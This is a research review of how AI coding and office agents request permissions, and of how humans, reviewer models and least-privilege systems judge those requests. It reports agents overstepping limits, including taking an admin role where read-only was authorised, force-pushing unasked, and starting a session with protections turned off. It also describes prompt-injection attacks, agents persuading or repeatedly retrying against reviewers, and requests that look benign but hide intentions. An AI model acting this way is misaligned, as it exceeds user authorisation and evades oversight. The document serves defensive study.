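*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came closer to testing how well people judge what an agent needs. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The day's goals required 11 of the 18 actions the assistant proposed. The other seven went beyond those goals, for example by adding $12 of travel insurance or reading private messages.

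Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, but their job was easier. Each prompt described the action in plain words, there were only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. Excessive requests are probably much rarer in ordinary work, which makes them easier to miss.

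In this group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, 35% approved reading private messages, and 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, although the task required none of these. People appear to have considered mainly whether an action would be helpful or harmful, and a call to an airport seems harmless.

Judging whether a request is necessary also takes knowledge that users often lack. In *An (Un)Necessary Evil*, Bongard-Blanchy, Sterckx and colleagues (2022) asked 400 British adults about the permissions of popular phone apps they used. Among Google Maps users, 98% understood why the app needed their location, but only 17% understood why it needed their contacts. On average, participants were uncertain about 56% of requests, either because they did not know why the app needed the permission or because they could not tell whether it mattered for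 their own use. Experts find this hard too, as their disagreements in *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* showed.

Sometimes the approval prompt leaves out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

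### Careful developers also approve without looking

Professional experience does not seem to ensure close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% often did so for at least one type. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards cannot replace reviewing the actions, because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving any trace in the finished program.

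Developers who were aware of the risks were more likely to skip close review. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long each person had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and tire of more prompts.

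In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Neither survey used a representative sample, and both relied on people's accounts of their own habits. Few people like to admit carelessness, so the true rates may be higher.

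### Do explanations help people decide?

Phone users have faced similar requests for much longer. In 2011, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and the user had to accept all of them or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when they had canceled an installation because of permissions.

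Phone makers later had apps request each permission when they first needed it, and let developers add a reason. In *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*, Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) tested such reasons on 772 smartphone users. *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026) reports that people in that experiment approved more requests when there was a reason, whatever the reason was.

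The result resembles an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), in which someone asked people at a copying machine to let them go first. When the asker had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% agreed when the asker claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the asker said only that they had to make copies. When the asker had 20 pages, 24% agreed without a reason, 24% agreed when the asker said they had to make copies, and 42% agreed when the asker claimed to be in a rush. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people did consider the content of reasons for small requests. They agreed less often when the reason was within the asker's control, such as not wanting to wait.

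A permission prompt is more like the five-page request, since approving it takes one click and any harm seems remote, so an empty justification from an agent might work as well as a real one. But Berke and Johnson's own experiment gives reason to doubt that the effect is reliable. They showed 2,579 American Android users location requests from an imaginary wallpaper app, a local news app and a ride-hailing app. The requests gave either no reason, an informative reason, an empty one, or one that mentioned advertising.

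The reasons had no detectable effect, even among the 32% of participants who could correctly identify the last reason they had seen. The type of app mattered much more. Only 2.4% refused location access to the ride-hailing app, while 42.9% refused it to the wallpaper app, which didn't need it.

Other research suggests that good explanations do affect people. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, reports that its researcher Elbitar found people feel better informed and more in control when they understand why an app needs access, and that both feelings made them more likely to approve. Taken together, these studies suggest that explanations either encourage approval or have no effect, with little reason to expect them to help people refuse what an app does not need. A detailed justification from an agent may therefore protect a user only if a person or software checks the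 evidence in it.

### Fewer and larger decisions

If people tire of small decisions, one remedy is to give them fewer, larger ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They probably read plans more closely, but a rejection may just mean that the user wants a different approach, so the higher rejection rate does not show that people notice when a plan involves more access than the task needs. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) cites earlier research in which users easily misjudged agents whose plans looked plausible but contained subtle errors.

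Another option is to ask users to confirm at a few chosen points during a task. *When Should Users Check?* (Salerno et al., 2025) compared this with a single confirmation at the end and reported that its 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks. This does not show that people catch more unneeded access that way.

Showing people fewer prompts may not help much by itself. For one group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight actions automatically and left ten for people to review, including all seven excessive ones. They blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, no better than the people who reviewed all 18. Anthropic's testers also missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in their sessions, when they had seen few prompts.

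A third group in Yan's experiment, which set standing rules, did worse. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions, and they blocked only about 40% overall. Yan recruited some of this group separately and compared whole designs, so the experiment does not show why these people approved more. They may have trusted the system more because they had set its rules.

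An overseer could instead decide on all of a task's permission requests together, which would make dangerous combinations easier to spot. But Android's old installation screen also grouped permissions, and few people read it. A grouped request from an agent would probably work better if it came once the task was clear and let the user refuse or narrow each item.

Good evidence supports offering a narrower option than the one requested. Berke and Johnson let participants choose between sharing their precise location and only their general area. Among those who granted access, 90.7% chose the precise location for the ride-hailing app, which needs it to arrange a pickup, and 71.3% chose the general area for the news app. A coding agent's permission prompt could similarly offer read access to one repository as an alternative to the write access the agent requested. The choice would help less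 when the agent needs no access at all, as the wallpaper app shows.

### Reserving people for irreversible steps

People could also review only the actions they cannot undo and leave the rest to software. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built a prototype along these lines. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. At that rate, someone who would otherwise see 200 prompts a day would see 20.

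This division matches what users say they want. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. The students most wanted the agent to ask first when it was emailing a professor, rating their wish for approval 4.65 out of 5. They also trusted the agent least on that task. They were less worried when it checked which file to submit for a grade, although a mistake there could have done them more harm. The researchers think the email stood out because nobody can recall it and another person sees it. However, the study had only one task of each kind, so other differences between the tasks could explain the result.

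It is less clear that people review the important requests well. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. But Wu and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than others did. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents fail. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

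People may review an action more carefully if they can see its effect. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review, including destructive commands and reading secret files. The survey can't show that the comparisons made them more careful, but a prompt that shows which files an agent will delete and whether a backup exists at least gives the user something to check.

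If people reviewed only irreversible steps, they would still miss many unneeded requests. A system that looks for destructive actions may let an agent read a file because reading changes nothing, and 98.1% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they were more willing to grant read-only access. But an agent that has read a private file can disclose it later. If people review only the most consequential requests, a fixed rule or a reviewer model has to check whether the agent needs the access it asks for in the others.

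## Can another model judge whether a request is needed?

Reviewer models now approve or block most actions for many users of coding agents. Anthropic has one in Claude Code, and OpenAI has one in Codex. Both mainly judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. The reviewer in AgentBouncer, a research system from November 2026, also judges whether the task requires the requested access, but the published tests don't show how much that judgement contributes.

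### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's version, auto mode, is the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. An action passes through up to three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do actions that match the user's own standing rules, although auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any command.
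2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. The reviewer model checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the launch of sub-agents.

An agent can therefore read a private file that its task doesn't require without the reviewer ever examining the action.

The reviewer works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, and is told to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced that to 0.4%.

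The second check also lets through some dangerous actions that the first one catches. Anthropic collected 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The first check alone missed 6.6% of them, and the two checks together missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two together could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

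In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, although the user had not mentioned force-pushing. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one. The reviewer is already instructed to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Anthropic tried rewording these instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

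The reviewer has more than twenty default rules about what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing safeguards or disrupting other people's work. Anthropic lists no category for access that is merely unneeded.

In one incident inside Anthropic, auto mode came close to judging need. A user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the whole account. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught the mismatch. The role was unneeded, unsafe and unauthorised, and the user had already stated the limit, so the reviewer could refuse the role without working out what the task required. If the user had asked Claude to "let the finance team see our cloud costs", the reviewer would have had to know that a narrower role existed.

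Vague instructions like that one are common. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked. The reviewer did not check 93 of the 253 actions that changed something, because edits inside the project skip it. Of the 160 actions it examined, it let through 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

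Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also tested the version of the reviewer available in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed it since. The reviewer originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

Anthropic also gave the reviewer more information after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with synthetic attacks. Apollo shared some successful attacks and held back a second set. On the second set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were more malicious than ordinary overeagerness, so the 7% figure isn't an update to the 17% figure.

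### Codex Auto-review

Codex works in a sandbox where, by default, it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. Its reviewer examines an action only when the agent asks to go beyond those limits. The triggers listed in OpenAI's *Auto-review* include commands that need to run outside the sandbox, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders, calls to outside apps that require approval, and visits to new websites.

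A review has four steps:

1. The agent requests approval for a particular action.
2. Codex sends the request to a separate reviewer agent, along with a shortened record of the session.
3. The reviewer decides and gives its reason. It can run read-only checks to fill gaps in the record, but it rarely does.
4. If the reviewer approves, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a materially safer way or to stop and ask the user.

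In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain that the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat the need for approval as another obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether to grant approval.

In an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, the sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Under manual approval, the user would have had to decide all 720.

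The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal sessions from March 2026. Trębacz and colleagues present this figure as a measure of convenience and compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved. Because users approve nearly everything, agreement with them is weak evidence that a request was needed. If even 5% of the 720 requests had gone beyond what the task needed, there would have been 36 such requests, but the reviewer denied only seven in total. Anthropic's 0.4% figure has a similar limitation, because an unneeded but harmless action counts as benign and a reviewer that refused it would score worse.

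OpenAI measured safety with synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, which involved unintended data transfers, weakened security or irreversible changes. It also denied 99.3% of attempts to use prompt injection to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. That second rate dropped to 90.2% when the researchers included deletions and tampering, though they considered most of the extra misses minor. The 90.3% isn't directly comparable with auto mode's results, because Anthropic's 52 overeager cases came from real sessions.

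According to OpenAI (2026), the reviewer can approve an action if the risk is low, or if the risk is high and the user has given enough authorisation. A low-risk request can therefore pass even if the task doesn't need it.

A reviewer that catches 90.3% of bad requests offers less protection if the agent can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of approval, the agent would succeed within three attempts 26% of the time and within ten attempts 64% of the time. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. The limit of ten catches an agent whose denials alternate with approvals, since each approval resets the count of consecutive denials. Real attempts are not independent, because the agent learns the reason for each denial, which can help it find either a safer method or a more persuasive request.

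In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested both products against prompt injection in an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex ran without approvals and 5.83% with Auto-review. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Claude models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so the test could show little about how much Anthropic's reviewer helps.

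### AgentBouncer

The reviewer in *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) checks what a tool actually does by examining its system calls. These are a running program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file, delete one or start another program. A separate component passes the program's web requests to the reviewer.

In one test of AgentBouncer, an attacker supplied a tool that checked whether a code change was in the right format, as advertised, but also deleted a file of group passwords. A reviewer that read only the tool call would have found nothing wrong. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the rest of the tool run, and the agent finished its task.

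An average task required about 28,000 decisions, far too many for a model to make individually. Sixty standing rules for common operations settled about 97% of them, and nearly all the rest matched a decision the reviewer model had already made during the same task. That left 7.8 requests per task for the model to decide.

For each of these, the model judges both need and safety, and combines them as follows:

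- It denies an unsafe request, however necessary the access is.
- It allows a safe request that the task clearly needs.
- In between, the less clear the need, the more certain it must be that the request is safe. A clearly safe request passes even if the need for it is unclear.

Suppose an agent requests permission to add a line to a file of commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal. The reviewer should allow the edit if the user asked for a change to a terminal setting stored in that file, because the task requires it. If the user asked only for an update to a project's documentation, the reviewer should deny the edit, which is unnecessary and could be exploited by an attacker. It may not yet be clear whether the agent needs a temporary file for trying out an idea, but creating one is harmless.

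Joos and Pradel tested the system on 340 attacks, which presented each of 85 harmful goals to the agent in four ways: through planted instructions, a malicious tool, a malicious script already on the computer, and a tampered code repository. During each attack, the agent was trying to fix a real software bug.

| Measure | Without AgentBouncer | With AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 99.41% | 10.59% |
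| Bugs fixed when there was no attack | 71.47% | 72.94% |
| Average time per task | 60 seconds | 108 seconds |

The difference in bugs fixed is about one task in 85, so the reviewer had no clear effect on the agent's ability to do its work. The reviewer added $0.0036, or 38%, to the cost of a task. Only one of the six alternatives had a similar rate of successful attacks, at 11.47%, but it blocked so many harmless actions that the agent fixed only 1.18% of the bugs.

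### Does the judgement of need make a difference?

These results show that AgentBouncer works well as a whole, but they don't show that its judgement of need is the reason. Joos and Pradel tried two variants, one of which removed the reviewer model and denied everything that the standing rules didn't cover. No attack succeeded, but the agent fixed only 8.24% of the bugs. The other variant switched both the agent and the reviewer to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. This variant reduced successful attacks to 7.65%.

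Neither variant kept the reviewer and removed only the question about need. Every attack in the test had a harmful goal, so a reviewer that considered only safety might have stopped most of them. A direct test would run the same reviewer with and without the question about need. It would also include requests that are safe and authorised but unnecessary, each paired with a task that does need the same access.

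The 36 successful attacks suggest that whether the task needed an action had limited influence on the reviewer's decisions in doubtful cases. Most involved a step that wasn't clearly malicious, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. In one type of attack, a program read a security configuration file and then tried to send its contents to an outside server. The reviewer denied the sending in all four versions of this attack, which prevented the leak, but in three of them it let the program read a file that the task didn't require. This is consistent with the system's aims, since Joos and Pradel exclude departures from the task that cause no direct harm.

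The false alarms provide some evidence about need, although Joos and Pradel didn't set out to collect it. When there was no attack, the reviewer denied at least one system call in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only about 7% of the tool calls with a denial then failed. The others finished without the access. For example, a command that lists files may look up the owners' names in a file of user accounts. If it can't open that file, it prints identification numbers instead. Joos and Pradel count such a denial as an error because the command was harmless, but it was correct as a judgement of need unless the agent had to know the names. Blocking one operation while the program continues is also a removal test that takes much less work than repeating the whole task.

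The reviewer can also grant too much access. To save time, it may extend an approval from one file to everything in the same folder. In one run, a harmless command needed to read a file about the computer's processors, and the reviewer extended the approval to a large system folder. A malicious tool later read a different file there without review. Reused approvals accounted for two of the 36 successful attacks.

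A stricter standard of need would prevent some of this excess, but models may apply it badly. In the phone experiment in *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently*, agents told to refuse anything not strictly necessary granted almost no unneeded permissions, but they also refused many that their tasks needed. AgentBouncer avoids many such refusals by letting clearly safe requests through, but this also allows harmless excess.

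### Should the reviewer read the agent's explanation?

The developers disagree about how much of the agent's own account a reviewer should receive.

| Material | Auto mode | Auto-review | AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | Yes | Relevant ones | The current one |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes | The one that explains the current call |
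| Results returned by tools | No | Relevant ones | No |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No | No |

Anthropic hides the agent's messages from the reviewer because the agent could talk it into a bad decision. An agent might claim, for instance, that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. The company wants its reviewer to judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said". Anthropic also hides tool results, because attackers can plant instructions in them.

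Anthropic also tested its reviewer with more and less information. The reviewer did worse on the overeager cases when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the fewest cases when it received only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. These results support giving the reviewer a short record that includes the user's instructions. They don't show that the agent's messages made the reviewer worse, because Anthropic describes adding them together with the tool results. Anthropic thinks the reviewer did worse partly because the longer record was harder to read.

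Removing this material deprives the reviewer of useful evidence. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. The loss is greater when judging need, because the best evidence of need is often that a narrower attempt failed. If an agent tries a read-only role and then requests a broader one, auto mode's reviewer can see both attempts, but not whether the read-only role worked.

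AgentBouncer's reviewer receives the message in which the agent explains its current tool call. Joos and Pradel consider this important because a system call is hard to interpret by itself. A program that writes dozens of temporary files might be running tests or doing something unrelated. But an agent misled by planted instructions may repeat them in its explanation. Attacks that planted instructions in the task succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for other attacks. The planted text also reached the reviewer directly as part of the task, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of the explanation. Joos and Pradel didn't test the reviewer without the explanation.

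OpenAI's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and the relevant tool results, so it can check whether a narrower command failed. It is also exposed to persuasion and planted text. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands the user had not approved, though they don't say which material misled it.

OpenAI doesn't show its monitor the agent's hidden reasoning, which might reveal a purpose that the visible messages conceal. A separate monitor can examine that reasoning. Anthropic considers checking actions and checking reasoning complementary, because either check can catch harm when the other finds nothing suspicious.

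### Giving the reviewer evidence without the argument

A reviewer can receive the facts behind a request without the agent's argument for it. Anthropic moved in this direction after Apollo's attacks, and now tells its reviewer whether a code repository is public or private and what unsaved changes a command might discard. Software collects both facts, so the agent can't slant them.

OpenAI has made a smaller change. In *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, Cunningham describes an update to Codex's public code that keeps the agent's written justification in a structured record of the action and no longer repeats it elsewhere as free text. This lets the reviewer distinguish the agent's argument from other text, though the reviewer still reads that argument.

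Software could go further and replace the argument with records. Suppose that, in the billing case, Claude had first tried a read-only role and the cloud service had rejected it. Claude might then write, "I have tried everything, and only the administrator role will work." The reviewer could get the useful part of that claim in four steps:

1. The agent gives the number of the tool call in which the read-only role failed.
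2. The runtime finds that call in its own log, along with the error code that the service returned.
3. The runtime adds every other role the agent tried, so that the agent can't report only the failures.
4. The reviewer receives these records without the agent's sentence.

The runtime should pass on the error code but not the full error message, because an attacker may be able to plant text in the message. With these precautions, a reviewer can safely use a claim about a past event or a system's current state. But no log can confirm a claim that no narrower role exists, so the reviewer would need the cloud service's own list of roles.

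Even if read-only access had really failed, Claude would not have been entitled to the administrator role. The user had authorised only that access, so its failure would have been a reason to go back to the user.

### Requests that look harmless

Better evidence doesn't help when an agent makes a reasonable request for a bad purpose. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions may make a request that looks benign, or may act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never checks. For example, a reviewer that judged need perfectly would still approve a request to download a software library if the task required the network connection, even if the agent also had another use for the connection.

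Harm may also come after the task has ended. Joos and Pradel note that an agent can write code that another system runs later, and that saving the code may look safe at the time. Their reviewer sees which file a program writes to, but not what it writes. This helps explain why five of 20 attempts to add malicious code to the terminal's startup file succeeded.

Several acceptable steps can also lead to a result that nobody would approve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was supposed to solve a problem but instead tried to recover other systems' private solutions, through steps that could each look acceptable alone. OpenAI paused the model's use and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it.

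OpenAI replayed earlier incidents with its new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company judged the actions they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model needed a command-line tool and started a second Codex session with the usual protections turned off. It could have used the tool with the protections on, so its choice was over-privileged by Yang and colleagues' definition.

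## Can the needed permissions be worked out without asking the agent?

An overseer can often estimate which permissions a task needs without relying on the agent's request. The user's instructions indicate what the agent must do, service providers publish the permission each operation requires, and logs record what earlier tasks used. In tests, systems that derived permissions from the task removed most excess access, but one withheld a necessary permission in nearly a quarter of tasks.

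### Calculating a minimal set from a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a program that sits between an agent and services such as Gmail and Slack. It relies on OAuth, the standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the user's password. Each OAuth scope permits a fixed set of operations. MiniScope arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, placing one above another if it permits all the same operations and more. Scope names can be misleading, since Outlook's "Mail.ReadWrite" doesn't include everything in "Mail.Read".

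The agent submits a plan that lists the operations it intends to carry out. MiniScope then solves an integer program, an optimisation problem in which each scope is either granted or not:

minimise the sum of c(s) · x(s) over all scopes s

subject to: for every operation in the plan, x(s) = 1 for at least one scope s that permits it

Here x(s) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and c(s) is the number of operations that the scope permits.

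Suppose the coding assistant plans to list the open issues in the private repository "shop" and read their comments. The issues permission allows both operations, while the pull-request permission allows only reading the comments. Suppose also that the issues permission covers 20 operations in all and the pull-request permission covers 15. A program that chose the narrowest permission for each operation separately would select both permissions, for a total of 35. The integer program selects only the issues permission, for a total of 20. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of 37 operations accept more than one scope.

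Zhu and colleagues had a language model write requests for ten real applications, then gave five models the same plans and scope tables that MiniScope used. The three proprietary models matched MiniScope's answer for 70–83% of requests and the two open models for 20–34%. Because the models were scored against MiniScope's answers, this comparison could not show a model doing better than MiniScope. Models may also have improved since. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, six frontier models chose a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, though they only had to pick from a list of sufficient options.

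The calculation also showed that commercial products requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations, when scopes covering 32 would have been enough for its tools. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, although the connector advertised only reading.

Counting operations is a crude measure of risk, because it treats deleting a file as no worse than reading one. *Incomparable Minima* gives an example from BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Two scopes each let an agent read a project's description. One permits 286 operations, of which 144 change something, and the other permits 565, of which 61 do. By MiniScope's default measure, the first is less risky, but an overseer worried about damage might prefer the second. Users can substitute another measure, but somebody has to choose it. Choices like this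 between scopes arose in about 30% of the tasks that the study generated from Microsoft's permission tables and 3.2% of those from Google's.

MiniScope also isn't fully independent of the agent, because the agent writes the plan. If a planted instruction in an email leads the agent to add "delete this email" to its plan, the program correctly calculates that the plan needs permission to delete. The user sees a request for that permission and has to notice that something is wrong. As Zhou and Zhang point out, even permissions that exactly match the plan are excessive if the agent chose a needlessly intrusive plan.

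### Predicting permissions from the user's words

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, leaves out the agent's plan and predicts permissions directly from the task description. The system applies three checks before the agent receives any credentials:

1. A fixed ceiling limits the agent to permissions that its department may use.
2. A small language model reads the task and predicts which permissions it requires.
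3. Rules drawn from company policy remove dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending web requests, unless the department's work calls for both.

Noyan tested this on an imaginary company with six departments and 15 permissions. A language model wrote 600 tasks and labelled each with the minimum permissions it needed, and an expert's independent labels agreed closely with the model's. Noyan trained the predictor on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan measured exposure by giving each permission one to three points for risk and comparing each arrangement with granting all 15.

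The department ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the exposure. Adding the predictor raised this to 84.4%, but 23 of the 100 tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed. Because the test was so small, the true rate of such tasks could plausibly be from 16% to 32%. The exposure figure also includes necessary permissions that were removed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The figure therefore has to be read together with the rate of false denials.

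Noyan compared three predictors, here without the ceilings:

| Predictor | Tasks given an unneeded permission | Tasks denied a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Simple word statistics | 33% | 43% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on the 500 tasks | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, shown six examples | 42% | 11% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. A predictor had to deny a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and its average precision had to be at least 0.90, meaning that on average at least 90% of the permissions it granted were needed. No setting of any predictor met both conditions.

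Some errors occurred because the permissions were too broad. A single permission to read databases accounted for a quarter of all unneeded grants. It covered both harmless and confidential tables, so even a perfect predictor would have had to grant too much. Noyan recommends splitting such permissions before trying to improve the predictor.

The rules against dangerous combinations had no effect while the predictor was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair of permissions. Without the predictor, the rules cut exposure by 11.5–13.6% in three departments but blocked 6–31% of their legitimate tasks. Nearly all of the blocked tasks would have used only one of the two permissions. Noyan therefore suggests enforcing these rules when an agent tries to use the second permission, but has not yet tested this. All the tasks were legitimate, so the study doesn't show how well the predictor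 works when an attacker has altered the description.

A predictor of this kind should easily rule out write access for "Summarise the open issues in 'shop'". "Fix the failing build" is harder because the repair might require a change to the code, a change to the build settings or only a second run, and the user doesn't specify which.

### Limiting recipients, amounts and repositories

Permission to read issues doesn't specify which repository, and permission to transfer money doesn't specify how much. Two other systems control these details as well as the kind of operation.

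*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn the user's task into rules about tool calls. A rule for the coding assistant might allow the tool that reads issues only when its repository argument is "shop". Software checks every call against the rules and blocks any they don't allow.

The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. If Alice asks in the email for a summary on Slack, the model proposes rules for reading mail and posting messages. Once the agent has found the right Slack account, the model restricts posting to that account. An SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical conditions, compares each new set of rules with the old one. New rules that only remove permissions take effect automatically, but somebody has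 to approve any that add permissions.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, Progent cut the success rate of prompt injections from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the number of tasks completed. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model that is easy to mislead. With Claude Sonnet 4, which resisted more attacks even without Progent, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

Shi and colleagues obtained the 1.0% figure when they approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so there was little to review. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's results could lead the model to loosen its own rules. The solver can detect that a change adds permissions, but it can't determine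 whether the user's task or an attacker prompted the change.

PAuth, a system by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, has each service work out for itself which calls to expect. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi card balance from a Chase account:

1. Both banks receive the user's task.
2. A model at Chase translates it into the payment to expect: from this user, to Citi, for the Citi balance divided by four.
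3. Citi gives the agent the balance with a digital signature, so the agent can't alter it.
4. Chase verifies the signature, calculates the amount and compares it with the agent's request.

If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. It asks the user before paying $101 or paying anyone else.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a spending limit. PAuth stopped all 634 calls to ask the user. With the tasks' original wording, 71 ran without a question and 29 needed the user's approval. One of the 29 was to add a colleague to "the necessary channels", but the task didn't name them. After the researchers rewrote the unclear tasks, all 100 ran without a question.

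The 71% figure is the better guide to ordinary use, but it may still be too high because benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real requests. PAuth is more precise than OAuth scopes but much harder to introduce, because every service must run a language model and adopt the new checks.

### Getting the answer from the service

Service providers can say which permission an operation requires, and some publish this information in a form software can read. Google lists the scopes that authorise each of more than 23,000 operations, and Microsoft publishes a similar table for Microsoft Graph, which covers Outlook, Teams and other products.

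Many providers are less helpful. *Least Privilege Calls to Amazon Web Services* found Amazon's documentation inadequate for determining which permissions a call needs, and worked them out independently for 707 methods. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) had to combine six kinds of evidence, including comments in the providers' code, to build a table for three cloud platforms. *Incomparable Minima* also examined published descriptions of 1,263 other programming interfaces. Most recorded how a program should log in, but not what the login would allow it to do.

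A service can also identify the needed permission when a program attempts an operation. If the program's token doesn't cover the operation, the service can return OAuth's standard "insufficient_scope" error, which may include the missing scope. The program can then ask the user for that scope and try again, which developers call a step-up.

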